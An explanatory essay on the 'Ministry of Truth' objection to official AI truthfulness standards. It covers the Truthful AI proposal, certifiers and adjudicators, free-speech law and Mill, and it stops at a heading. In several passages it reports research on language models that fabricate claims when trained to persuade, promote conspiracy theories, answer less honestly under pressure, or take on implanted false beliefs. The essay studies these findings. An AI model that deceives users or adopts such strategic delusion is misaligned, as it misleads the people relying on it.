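# The Ministry of Truth objection to official AI truthfulness standards

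## What an official truthfulness standard for AI would be

An official AI truthfulness standard is a rule about how truthful an AI system's statements must be, backed by a public or publicly recognised body that would test AI systems, judge disputed statements, or both. Critics fear that any body with such power will end up deciding which opinions AI systems may voice. This is the Ministry of Truth objection, named after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

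Eight researchers worked the idea of such standards out at length in October 2021. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, asked what rules should govern false statements by AI systems, who could apply those rules, and what could go wrong, a Ministry of Truth included. Seven of the eight worked at the University of Oxford, most of them at its Future of Humanity Institute, and the eighth worked at OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. (Confusingly, Evans now directs a research group in Berkeley with the same name as the paper.)

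### Falsehoods that work

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2021 GPT-3 was the best known of them, and it got a lot wrong. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it would answer that you get seven years of bad luck. Mistakes like that did not worry Evans and colleagues much, because most people knew better than to trust GPT-3 and its errors served nobody's purpose.

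Those remarks are now out of date, and so is part of the forecast that accompanied them. Evans and colleagues expected that size alone would not stop models that imitate web text from repeating popular misconceptions. Early results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions, supported this, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that even larger models later did better. Confident guessing has been harder to fix. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames tests that reward a model for guessing over admitting that it does not know.

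Evans and colleagues feared a different sort of harm, from systems that choose whichever of many fluent sentences gets results. Suppose a company trains a system to sell things. The system tries various wordings, and training strengthens those that lead to a sale. If a false wording sells better than a true one and buyers rarely notice, training will strengthen the false one. Nobody at the company has to want this, or even know about it. Evans and colleagues therefore define an AI lie without reference to intention, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

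An AI system's falsehoods can do more harm than a human writer's because the system can tailor an argument to each of millions of people. A human writer can reach millions with one article or tailor an argument to one person, but can hardly do both at once. An AI system could also tell falsehoods only to the people who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that nobody who could expose the falsehoods hears them.

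This was mostly conjecture in 2021, but it now has some experimental support. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had two small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved a juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the models made about one fabricated claim per game at the start of training and more than six after a hundred steps. Penalising misconduct reduced it, but coercive tactics fell more than distortion did, and the models lost much of their gain in persuasiveness. A seller who cares only about sales therefore has little reason to add such a penalty.

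The juror in those games was itself a language model, so we can't infer from the result what people would fall for. Two other experiments involved people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models that had learned to write product descriptions for simulated customers also became better at selling to real ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, under instructions that allowed lying, could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Later corrections undid the damage, which is some reason for optimism, but a correction has to reach the person who heard the falsehood.

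### Why truthfulness and not honesty

Suppose a plane passes overhead and an AI system takes it for a bird. If the system then tells you "It's a bird", it is honest, because its statement matches its belief. It is not truthful, because its statement does not match the world. Evans and colleagues use this bird-or-plane case to separate two properties that everyday talk runs together, and they add a third to connect them:

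- A system is truthful if everything it states is true.
- A system is honest if it believes everything it states.
- A system is undeluded if everything it believes is true.

An honest system is therefore truthful if it has no false beliefs, but may not be otherwise. A system that never outputs anything meets all of these standards, so developers have to aim for usefulness as well. Since no system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues in practice count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

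Policing honesty would be less controversial than policing truthfulness. An inspector can check honesty by comparing a system's statements with the system's own beliefs, without judging whether those beliefs are true. Checking truthfulness requires the inspector to decide what is true, which is what the Ministry of Truth objection is about.

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness anyway, partly because an AI's beliefs are so hard to inspect. It was unclear whether GPT-3 had any, and a developer who wanted to mislead people could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. A spokesperson can also mislead people by repeating in good faith something her colleagues know to be false. A network of AI systems could do the same without any part of it contradicting its own beliefs.

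The argument about inspection has since lost some of its force. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They ask a neutral question several times, then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, and compare the answers. Of the 30 models they tested, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. So researchers can roughly measure honesty, and it differs from accuracy.

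But a test like this can't catch a system that believes the falsehood, and that possibility was the other main reason for the choice. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying something false, the system can collect both rewards by coming to believe the false thing. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". It might happen by accident, or a developer might cause it on purpose. The researchers thought causing it would be especially easy if someone could change a system's beliefs temporarily, on demand.

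That sounds less far-fetched today than it did in 2021. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The models often went on to use such claims in related tasks and to defend them when challenged. Blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, took hold much less firmly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came close to the on-demand version by training one small model to act as if it believed whatever claim appeared in a marked place in its instructions. On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, it did so 86% of the time, up from 9% before, though it gave way more easily under pressure than models trained on a single false fact.

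Both teams set out to produce false beliefs for use in safety research. There is weaker evidence that training can produce them by accident. As the courtroom models of Wei and colleagues learned to persuade, they got worse at recognising fabricated claims, which looks like a mild case of strategic delusion. These results make the choice of truthfulness over honesty look better than it did in 2021, at least for plausible falsehoods, which sales claims usually are.

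### From false to negligently false

A rule that simply banned false statements would be unworkable, and Evans and colleagues amend it twice.

The problem with the simple ban is that nobody, including the inspectors, has a complete list of falsehoods. Inspectors can only judge how likely a statement is to be false. The standard therefore targets suspected falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and the wording, so even a statement that is probably true can fail if the system presents it as certain.

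This is still unfair to a system that had no way of knowing better, because it makes little sense to punish anyone for a false statement that all the available information supported. The final version therefore targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had access to, how well AI at the time understands the subject, and what standards of evidence apply in the field. It does not depend on why the system made the statement. Nor does it depend on how capable that particular system is, since companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak ones.

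As a result, a system can make a false statement without breaking the rule, and can break it with a statement that later proves true.

Evans and colleagues proposed judging an AI system only by what it said, because intention and harm are both hard to prove. Human law often punishes only falsehoods that hurt someone, and often requires an intention to deceive as well. But it is hard to establish that software intended anything. To prove harm, someone has to trace a statement's effects far beyond the conversation, and people who never learn that they were deceived will not complain. The proposed rule would cover only falsehoods, not true statements that mislead, and a system could almost always decline to answer.

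### One sales claim, from test to complaint

The paper "Truthful AI" gives the example of an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, one band of it. This section assumes they are sun hats and traces how the arrangement that Evans and colleagues describe would handle the claim.

A software company, the developer, builds the sales system. Before release, it hands the system to a certifier, who tests it against the truthfulness standard. The certifier wants to know how often the system states negligent falsehoods on average, and how bad the worst ones are. If a system goes wrong once in a thousand answers, the certifier needs thousands of conversations to measure the rate, far too many for people to check by hand. Automated testers are cheaper, but they may not behave like shoppers. Suppose they ask about sizes, washing and returns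 but hardly ever about sunlight, and the system passes.

A hat retailer now puts the system on its website and gives it the goal of selling hats. The retailer is the principal, the party that decides where the system is used and what it is for. A shopper, the user, asks whether a certain hat is good for the beach, and the system replies that the hat blocks almost all UV light. She buys it, finds out that it doesn't, and complains.

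Her complaint goes to an adjudicator, who judges challenged statements after release. The adjudicator needs a record of the conversation and has to decide whether the claim was likely false and whether an AI system should have recognized that. If nearly every comparable system gave a more truthful answer about the same hats, even "I don't know", that would count heavily against the hat seller.

If the claim was negligent, someone has to be held responsible. That could be the developer, if it built the system to increase sales and took no care to make it truthful, or the retailer, if it told the system to exaggerate or gave it inflated figures. If the error came from a laboratory report that everyone had good reason to trust, the falsehood was probably not negligent, and nobody should be held responsible.

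In practice, one party might fill several of these roles, and some roles might not be filled. A large retailer might build its own system, and a scheme might have adjudicators but no certifiers. The word "evaluator" covers anyone who certifies or adjudicates, whether a person, an organisation or another AI system. Evans and colleagues see advantages in having both certifiers and adjudicators, because certifiers can stop a bad system before it reaches customers, and adjudicators can see what a system tells customers once it is in use. A developer could still submit one system for certification and deploy another, so Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits, with any developer caught doing this losing its certificate.

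### The forms a standard could take

Evans and colleagues lay out a wide range of options for who would run the scheme and whom it would bind. An optional standard would work like a quality label. The hat retailer could pay for certification and display the certificate, and shoppers who care about truthfulness could look for it. A mandatory standard would apply to every system in some domain, so shoppers would not need to check for a certificate.

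The standard might apply to a single app store, to one industry or use, such as AI that sells travel, or to a whole country, with licensed exceptions for people such as researchers who study untruthful systems. A broader domain could bring larger benefits but also a larger risk of harmful overregulation. While only a few organisations control capable AI systems, a government can enforce the standard by regulating them directly. Evans and colleagues thought that platforms which admit only truthful systems might be more practical once there are many such organisations, some beyond the reach of any one country's courts.

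The evaluators might be new organisations, or existing governmental or private standards bodies that take on the work. They might also be departments inside technology companies, like Facebook's content moderators, or a dispersed community like Wikipedia's volunteers. Independent groups could also test deployed systems by trying to make them state falsehoods, then publish the results, as consumer watchdogs do with other products.

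This range runs from a voluntary label managed by a trade association to a state agency with power over every AI system in the country. The Ministry of Truth objection has more force against the agency, but Evans and colleagues endorsed neither. They thought that well-made standards would probably do more good than harm. They declined to say which institutional form was best, and called for small experiments in narrow domains before anything bigger. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a public question session held the same month, Cotton-Barratt, Evans and colleagues (2021) gave readers much the same answer. One of them wrote that there was not yet any concrete regulation, on truthfulness or anything else, that they would be excited to push. They still expected regulation to come, because governments or companies would respond somehow if AI systems kept deceiving people in new ways, and it seemed better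 to have thought about it beforehand.

They also set out what certification and adjudication would each require, and how each could go wrong:

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information the evaluator needs | Full access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Conditions for it to work | People treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to challenge, and violations bring penalties |
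| Danger to new work | Certifiers may not know how to evaluate new designs, which could stifle innovation | Poor rulings could stifle original ideas |
| Danger of abuse | Certifiers could demand "brainwashed" systems | Whoever captures the adjudicator could censor individual claims |

Capture, in the last row, means that a group that wants something other than accurate judgments gains control of an evaluator. Evans and colleagues do not explain what they mean by "brainwashed" systems. Presumably they mean that a captured certifier could refuse every system that might ever voice some unwelcome view, so developers would train the view out before release. Outsiders would find this censorship hard to see, because there would be no offending statement and no ruling to dispute. A captured adjudicator would have to work more openly, condemning one claim at a time, though developers would soon learn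 which claims to avoid.

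## The case that an arbiter of AI truth becomes a censor

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the Ministry of Truth supplies the fictional state of Oceania with its newspapers, textbooks, films and novels. The main character, Winston Smith, works there rewriting old newspapers. When the state is about to cut the chocolate ration after promising not to, he replaces the printed promise with a warning that a cut is likely. His colleagues then replace every filed copy of that issue with the new version and destroy the originals. Afterwards the ruling Party appears to have been right all along, and nobody can produce a document that proves otherwise.

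Winston's ministry deliberately invents falsehoods and alters the evidence. The kind of AI evaluator that Evans and colleagues describe would instead judge statements made by other people's systems. It would not alter the archives, and it might sincerely be trying to get the facts right. People who disagreed with it would remain free to say so, whereas in Oceania they would be arrested.

The comparison fits better when people try to check a claim. A citizen of Oceania who doubts an official figure has nowhere else to look it up. If most people looked things up by asking AI systems, and one body decided what all those systems could say, a doubter would be in a similar position. Retraining a system to drop a claim is also roughly like destroying the old newspapers, because the old answers stop appearing and most users will have kept no copy to compare with the new ones.

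### A lie about a medal

A US Supreme Court opinion also mentions Orwell's ministry. The case began in 2007, when Xavier Alvarez, a new board member of a Californian water district, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Neither claim was true. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely, with up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the Act by six votes to three because it violated the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

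Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, accepted that the lie was deliberate and its meaning clear, but he objected to the power that the Act implied. If the government may punish this lie simply for being a lie, it may list subjects on which falsehoods are crimes, and he saw "no clear limiting principle" to that power. American constitutional tradition, he wrote, rejects the idea that the country needs "Oceania's Ministry of Truth". He added that the mere existence of such a power would make people wary of speaking, even if the government never used it.

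Only four of the nine justices signed that opinion. Two more voted to strike down the Act but applied a less demanding test, as National Review reported at the time. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, saw no risk to valuable speech. He pointed out that Alvarez's own lawyer, when asked what truthful speech the Act might deter, conceded there was none.

Kennedy also left many laws against falsehood in place, including those on fraud, perjury, defamation and lying to federal officials. His opinion would do little to protect a retailer whose AI system makes a sale by exaggerating how well a hat blocks sunlight. Congress responded in 2013 with a new Stolen Valor Act, which covers only people who lie about military service to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit, as Hudson notes in the *First Amendment Encyclopedia*.

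But those other laws survive because each deals with something more than falsity, such as a cheated buyer, a damaged reputation or a corrupted trial. In fraud cases and cases about public officials, the speaker must also have known that the statement was false or been reckless about it. Evans and colleagues left harm and intention out of their standard, which makes it quite close to what Kennedy complained of, a measure that "targets falsity and nothing more".

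An AI system's freedom to lie may matter much less than that of a person like Alvarez, as Evans and colleagues suggest. This is a good answer to concerns about the speaker's rights, but a weaker one to Kennedy, who was mostly worried about what the government would be able to do next.

### Mill and the assumption of infallibility

The older source of the objection is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion as false assumes that they cannot be wrong, because they decide the question for other people and stop them from hearing the other side. He did not object to people feeling sure, or to governments acting on their best judgment, since everyone has to act on some belief. But Mill thought we are entitled to rely on a belief only because critics have been free to refute it and have failed, so a censor who forbids refutation removes the best reason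 for thinking the censor is right.

Silencing a mistaken opinion can still do harm, because it may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is entirely false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget why they believe the opposite.

American judges have more often relied on a related idea, the marketplace of ideas. Zhang, in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024), traces it from John Milton and Thomas Jefferson to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1919 that the best test of truth is whether a thought wins acceptance in the competition of the market. On this view, a government that interferes too much in the competition is deciding for people which ideas to accept. Zhang adds that scholars now broadly agree that the market works badly in practice. It favours ideas that suit those already in power, people judge claims by their political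 tastes, and some conspiracy theories keep gaining acceptance.

These failures weaken Mill's argument less than Holmes's, because Mill's depends only on the possibility that the censor is mistaken. Mill never claimed that truth would win, and he called the idea that it always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood.

Mill's argument does not fully apply to AI. When an evaluator stops AI systems from making a claim, people can still make it, so the other side can still be heard. More of his argument applies as AI systems supply more of what people hear.

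### The argument step by step

With Orwell, Kennedy and Mill in hand, the objection can be set out as a chain:

1. Someone must decide which statements are false.
2. Those decisions will reach contested claims, on which informed people disagree without any of them making an obvious error.
3. The power to decide attracts people who want to use it for their own ends.
4. Errors persist, because later rulings and later AI systems build on earlier ones.
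5. The deciding body therefore comes to police opinion.

It is hard to deny that a truthfulness standard needs someone to decide what is true. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a long critique of the paper by Evans and colleagues, argues that a standard that aims at truthfulness can only require credibility, as judged by whoever certifies and adjudicates. The easiest way for a developer to pass is to train for credibility, which may not be the same as training for truth. Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that every mechanism they could specify would make errors. But the need for a fallible judge does little to show that the judge will become a censor. Juries decide what is false in every fraud trial, and few people think of a jury as a Ministry of Truth.

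**Contested claims.** The claim that rulings will reach contested matters is stronger than it may look. People complain about statements they care about and disagree with, and rarely about settled facts such as the boiling point of water. An adjudicator who waits for complaints will therefore see far more contested claims than a typical sample of statements would contain.

The adjudicator could try to decline such cases, but would first have to decide which claims are contested. A commenter on the summary that Evans and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that "it is often controversial whether a given statement is controversial". A committed partisan may see the other side's disagreement as bad faith.

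The same commenter gave an example from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Donald Trump said that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact rated this false. Joe Biden said that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you", and PolitiFact rated this half true. Both statements rule out any exception if taken literally, but mean "very few cases" if taken loosely. The commenter thought PolitiFact had taken Trump literally and Biden loosely.

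A reply in the same discussion defended a smaller gap between the ratings, arguing that "whatsoever" requires the literal reading. Someone else answered that "cannot" is stronger still, since it means a thing is impossible, not just that it didn't happen. They were all arguing about how strictly to read a sentence, not about guns or vaccines. An evaluator who reads one side strictly and the other loosely can favour a party without getting any facts wrong.

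On the other hand, many of the questions people ask, such as those about science or a local business, are not controversial. A 2021 reply in the discussion made this point and added that AI systems were getting plenty of those questions wrong, so a standard could do a lot of good without addressing political questions. Some statements, like Alvarez's false claim to a medal, can be checked and shown to be false. So some rulings, probably including the most fiercely fought, will concern contested claims, but most need not.

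A party that controlled an evaluator could have AI systems repeat its claims to everybody while appearing only to correct mistakes. That power is so valuable that it would be surprising if nobody tried to get it. Evans and colleagues warned that if there are many evaluators, some group might capture at least one of them. Another commenter on the paper's summary found this too hopeful, arguing that almost every such body is already captured to some degree and that more influential bodies are more likely to be captured. The commenter considered Wikipedia the best exception, but thought that even it had been partly captured.

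The commenter offered no count to support this, and "to some degree" is too broad, since it covers both a body that slants one ruling in a thousand and one that rules however a ministry tells it to. It would be more useful to know what share of an evaluator's rulings are wrong because of bias, and how that compares with whatever people would otherwise rely on. But the direction of the claim seems right to the extent that nobody has a motive to capture a body whose rulings change nothing.

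### Capture and ossification

Evans and colleagues raise the Ministry of Truth objection themselves near the end of their paper, and their version is more careful than most later ones. They distinguish two ways a truthfulness standard could go bad. It could be captured, or it could ossify, so that an honest mistake becomes a lasting official view.

Even brief capture of an adjudicating body can lead to ossification. Suppose a political movement gets sympathetic judges appointed, and they rule that some claim unwelcome to the movement is a negligent falsehood. If the body follows precedent, later judges with no loyalty to the movement will keep applying the ruling.

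Truthfulness standards can also entrench a society's mistaken beliefs without anyone acting in bad faith. One early reader of the paper imagined a sixteenth-century society with the same standards and technology, and concluded that its AI systems would tell people to cure fevers with leeches.

In that example, a system's statement that leeches do nothing for fever would count as a negligent falsehood. By the standards of evidence that physicians then accepted, the statement was very probably false, and any system that had read the medical books could have known that. The evaluators would condemn the statement and pass a system that recommended leeches. This would happen even if everyone followed the rules and no interest group had captured the evaluators.

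The reader took this to mean that such a standard enforces whatever the majority accepts. That goes a bit too far, since evaluators can give more weight to experiments than to popular opinion, and on many subjects expert knowledge is now very reliable. But evaluators are still limited to what is known at the time. Mill made the same point when he wrote that ages are no more infallible than individuals.

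A defender of standards could fairly reply that people hold on to mistakes without an official body's help, as doctors did when they bled patients for centuries. The question is whether a standard would make mistakes last longer, and it might do so in at least three ways.

Precedent is one way an arbiter's mistakes could become entrenched. Training data is another. Zhang notes that the more often a claim occurs in a language model's training text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. If every approved system gives the approved answer, and AI systems write a growing share of the world's text, that answer will appear more often in the next generation's training text and dissenting answers will appear less often. Evaluators will also probably use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, and an automated judge trained on past rulings would tend to reproduce their mistakes.

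These arguments rest on reasoning about mechanisms, not measurement, and the argument from training data is the weakest. Later models, trained differently, got better at resisting popular misconceptions, which would not have happened if models could only repeat what is most common in their training data.

Capture and ossification also need different remedies, which can conflict. An evaluator that easily reopens old rulings will correct its honest mistakes sooner, but anyone who captures it can also overturn sound rulings sooner.

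Evans and colleagues also see a danger to human speech. Their standards would bind only AI systems, but they warn that badly chosen ones could gradually make people's beliefs rigid, and that rules made for machines could spread into the norms and laws that govern people. The standards would also affect human speech more directly, because someone who asks an AI system to help write a letter to a newspaper would get a draft that already complies with them, whether or not the law covers letters.

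### From facts to opinions

Even if an evaluator rules on contested claims and makes lasting mistakes, why would it end up policing opinion when it rules only on facts?

Opinions depend on factual claims. An evaluator might allow AI systems to argue for a higher minimum wage but treat it as negligent to say that a rise would eliminate few jobs. The systems could still state the opinion but could no longer give one of the main reasons for it, even though the evaluator had ruled only on a factual claim.

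Developers' caution would add to this effect. Under the proposed standard, a system risks a penalty if it states a falsehood and almost none if it declines to answer. After a few rulings on wages and jobs, a prudent developer might train its systems to avoid the whole subject, including true statements about it. This is the chill that Kennedy feared, applied to AI. It has a limit, because a system that refuses too many questions will lose users to one that answers them.

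To become a censor, an evaluator must also make mistakes that lean the same way or last. An evaluator that made random mistakes and corrected them within a few months would be inaccurate and annoying, but it would not be policing anyone's opinions. The objection therefore depends heavily on capture and ossification, and much less on the bare fact that someone must decide what is false.

### Why AI may raise the stakes

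A handful of AI systems can each answer questions from millions of people. If one evaluator governs them all, a single ruling can change what they tell everyone who asks. A censor of printed books has to deal with many printers, and a banned book can survive if one of them works abroad. Changes to AI answers are also hard to notice, because the conversations are private and users don't see that the answer used to be different or that someone else once got another one.

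Evans and colleagues expected AI-produced speech to become a much larger share of meaningful communication over the following decades, perhaps even most of it. They also thought the core of the first standards might last for decades, as a constitution does. They offered this as a reason to design standards carefully and early. A critic can use the same forecast to argue against creating the evaluator, because a mistake in a constitution is very hard to correct.

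A concentrated market is a worry even without an evaluator, though. Developers already decide what their systems will say, and Zhang warns that if a few companies do most of the work of aligning chatbots, they could gain too much influence over the chatbots' values and, through them, over everyone's. Removing the official arbiter would therefore leave several private ones. The objector can answer that users who dislike one company's system can switch to another, but can't opt out of a mandatory national standard. That answer holds as long as the companies' systems differ.

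### The free-market version

Some critics base their argument on this kind of competition. In *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, published in the American political magazine *Ripon Forum*, Mattox and Krosse argue that truth cannot be programmed and that people have to discover it through open debate. Both work for the philanthropic network Stand Together, Mattox as a constitutional lawyer. They want governments to resist regulating AI "in the name of truth" and want competing developers to improve under public pressure.

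Mattox and Krosse's main example is China, where the rules require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values". When asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, the Chinese system DeepSeek replied that a plain yes or no might not fit the official narrative. Mattox and Krosse also cite a report from The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, that compared how six major nations regulate AI and ranked the United States first and China last. The report also examined eight leading models and found that those from more open societies were generally better at "truth-seeking".

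The Chinese case shows that a government can make AI systems repeat its line, and will if it wants to. It is weaker evidence about truthfulness standards, because Chinese regulators asked for ideological conformity from the start, while the objection predicts that rules meant to prevent negligent falsehoods will gradually become censorship. The comparison of models is suggestive at best, because it covers only eight models and open societies differ from closed ones in many ways besides their AI rules.

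Mattox and Krosse propose public rankings as a remedy. They point out that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, ranks universities on free speech, and that the top scores rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026. They think a regular "truth-seeking scorecard" could do the same for AI. But whoever compiled the scorecard would have to decide what counts as seeking truth, and would therefore be an evaluator, though one without the power to punish. The proposal is close to the voluntary label at the mild end of the range that Evans and colleagues considered.

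The two sides differ in how much they trust buyers. Competition rewards truthful systems only to the extent that buyers notice when an AI system misleads them and switch to another. The experiments on AI persuasion give reason to doubt that they will, since people found the models that promoted conspiracy theories more informative.

### "Will" and "might"

The objection has a strong version, that an official arbiter of AI truth will become a censor, and a weak version, that the risk of this outweighs the benefits.

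The strong version of the argument requires every step to hold. If each of the first four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but a conclusion can easily be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. For a narrow voluntary label for travel-booking systems, some of the steps would have well below an 80% chance of holding.

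The weak version is much harder to dismiss. Let *p* be the probability that a standard turns into censorship, *H* the harm if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. The standard is a bad bet whenever *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *p* is 10%, it is a bad bet when the harm is more than nine times the benefit. A critic who expects censorship to spread through every major AI system and last for decades may well believe the harm is that large. Kennedy's argument belongs with the weak version, since he thought the mere potential for abuse did harm. Evans and colleagues also call the threat worth considering seriously, though they expect well-made standards to do more good than harm.

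The size of *B* depends on what would happen without a standard, and one commenter on the paper's summary thought that might not be so bad. Developers would train AI systems to say whatever gets clicks, and people would find out that a lot of it was rubbish and stop trusting the systems. But if politicians and chief executives read the paper and liked it, they would build "prestigious Ministries of Truth" that train AI systems to be "truthful", which in practice would mean keeping to the party line. Where the line was plainly wrong, the systems would learn either to deceive people or to believe the falsehood themselves. The commenter thought all this would have happened anyway, but that it would now happen faster, and that people would believe the results more readily because the right ministries had certified them.

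In *AMA on Truthful AI*, the public question session on the paper, someone raised a similar worry and the respondent disputed its premise. A system that constantly produces blatant falsehoods is not very useful, so developers have reason to make their systems fairly accurate on uncontroversial subjects. On controversial ones, they still face pressure to stay close to what the intended audience already believes. Human charlatans say false things all the time and keep devoted followers, and AI charlatans could do the same with far more opportunity to experiment. Some kind of regulation would probably come even if nobody had written a paper about it.

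The questioner accepted most of this, including that regulation was the likely default. If so, the fair comparison is between a standard that somebody has thought about and one that a government improvises after a scandal. The questioner guessed that rules inspired by the paper would plausibly be better than the default, but mostly not that different.

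## The reply from narrow scope

In their first reply to the Ministry of Truth objection, Evans and colleagues argue that a truthfulness standard need only prohibit clear falsehoods. It does not have to settle disputes, and it can leave AI systems free to say almost anything else. They write that the most promising rules would try to "avoid egregious untruths" without forcing AI systems to conform.

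If this reply works, the objection fails at its second step, where rulings reach contested claims. An evaluator that ruled only on matters like how much sunlight a hat blocks would have little chance to police opinion, and a political movement would gain little by capturing it.

### What the standard would leave alone

Evans and colleagues argue that even an unreliable or captured evaluator would do limited damage, because the standard would bind AI systems and not people. Society could still consider new ideas.

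The standard would also apply first to severe falsehoods, which are claims that any well-informed person would judge obviously far from the truth. Evans and colleagues think the case for penalising these is stronger than the case for penalising small inaccuracies, and that stopping them would prevent a good part of the harm from AI lies.

One critic of the paper suspects that much of the harm would take other forms. A system that benefits from misleading people and can no longer tell obvious lies may make more use of half-truths, emotional appeals and well-chosen stories. The critic compares it to a strong chess program that is forbidden to checkmate with its queen but would still beat almost everyone by other means.

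Evans and colleagues have a partial answer, which they call truthfulness amplification. A shopper who suspects that a sales system is misleading her can ask it whether she would change her mind after a day of independent research, or whether a trusted third party would call the conversation misleading. A false answer may well be a clear falsehood, so the narrow rule could cover it even if it didn't cover what the system said earlier. This helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and a system with detailed information about its users could mislead only those who are unlikely to be suspicious.

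There is also a little evidence that not all of the harm would shift to tactics the standard doesn't cover. When Wei and colleagues penalised misconduct by their courtroom models, the models lost much of their gain in persuasiveness, so they had not found equally effective tactics that escaped the penalty, though more capable models might.

Another worry is that the scope will not stay narrow. Evans and colleagues want standards to start lenient and become more demanding as AI improves, and they think rules against minor inaccuracies may eventually be desirable. A critic could fairly say that agreeing to the narrow standard means agreeing to whatever it grows into. The best answer is probably to separate stricter accuracy from wider subject matter. Requiring hat sellers to be more precise about sunlight gives the evaluator no power over what AI systems say about wages. A founding law could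 let the evaluator raise the required accuracy on its own, but make it return to the legislature before taking on a new subject.

An AI system could also stay silent, because an evaluator could forbid it to make a claim but could rarely order it to make one. A system without good evidence for an official view would therefore not have to repeat it. Orwell's ministry, by contrast, put the official version into every newspaper.

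Refusing to answer can reveal information, though. If an AI assistant tells callers that its owner is well whenever she is well, and declines to answer whenever she is ill, callers will soon work out what a refusal means. Evans and colleagues would have the assistant refuse questions about her health every time, so that a refusal carries no information. But the assistant would then also withhold many harmless answers.

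### The caveat rule

Silence is a poor solution for politics and economics, where people want to hear the arguments. For questions that evaluators don't know how to settle, Evans and colleagues suggest letting an AI system take a side if it adds a caveat that the statement is uncertain or disputed.

One of the paper's examples is a contested claim about how minimum wage laws affect employment. A system that says "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" fails, because it presents a disputed finding as settled. It passes if it says that such laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and adds that many people read the evidence differently. Presumably the same standard applies to a system that takes the opposite view. The evaluator only has to judge whether the wording was too confident, and can do that without knowing who is right.

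This greatly weakens the worry that rulings on facts would strip opinions of their supporting reasons. AI systems could still say, with a caveat, that a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs. They could also report what surveys of economists have found, or summarise the arguments on each side, without a caveat, because anyone can check those facts. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a knowledgeable journalist whom users can question in person. The system might still cherry-pick its evidence, and users would have to ask it further questions.

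Putting a number on a claim does not necessarily make it cautious. If a system announces, after considering all the evidence, that God is exactly 72% likely to exist, it implies that there is little point in looking further. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators penalise such a claim whether the number was too high or too low.

Their other example goes further, because it concerns a question that isn't seriously disputed. A system may say that the Earth seems flat to it if it adds that most people, including almost every scientist, disagree. This is allowed because evaluators can be wrong about supposedly settled questions too, and people correct a mistaken consensus by exploring alternatives to it.

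The imagined sixteenth-century society that treats fevers with leeches shows the benefit better than the flat Earth example. Under the caveat rule, an AI system there could not have flatly stated that leeches do nothing for fever, but it could have called this likely while acknowledging that nearly every physician disagreed. People could still have heard the correct view, and a curious physician could have tested it.

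Evans and colleagues would also suspect that the standard was heading in a bad direction if AI systems could not express certain opinions, whatever caveats they attached. They suggest wording that would let a system disagree openly with its evaluators, which Oceania would be unlikely to tolerate. The system would say that its next statement "would probably be considered false by the truth adjudication system", and that it was making the statement so that people could reassess it.

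Outsiders can check for this warning sign, which makes it more useful than a promise of restraint. A newspaper could list unpopular opinions, ask every certified system to state each one with a caveat, and publish the refusals. It would have to test the systems and not just read the rulebook, because a nervous developer might train a system to avoid a subject that no evaluator had banned.

However, a refusal would not prove that the evaluator was to blame. The critic who made the chess comparison also describes "cherished illusions", falsehoods that almost everyone believes and badly wants to keep believing. The critic doubts that a company would stand by an AI system that told the public a truth 95% of them found horrible even to contemplate, so permission to dissent may do little good.

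### Who decides what is controversial

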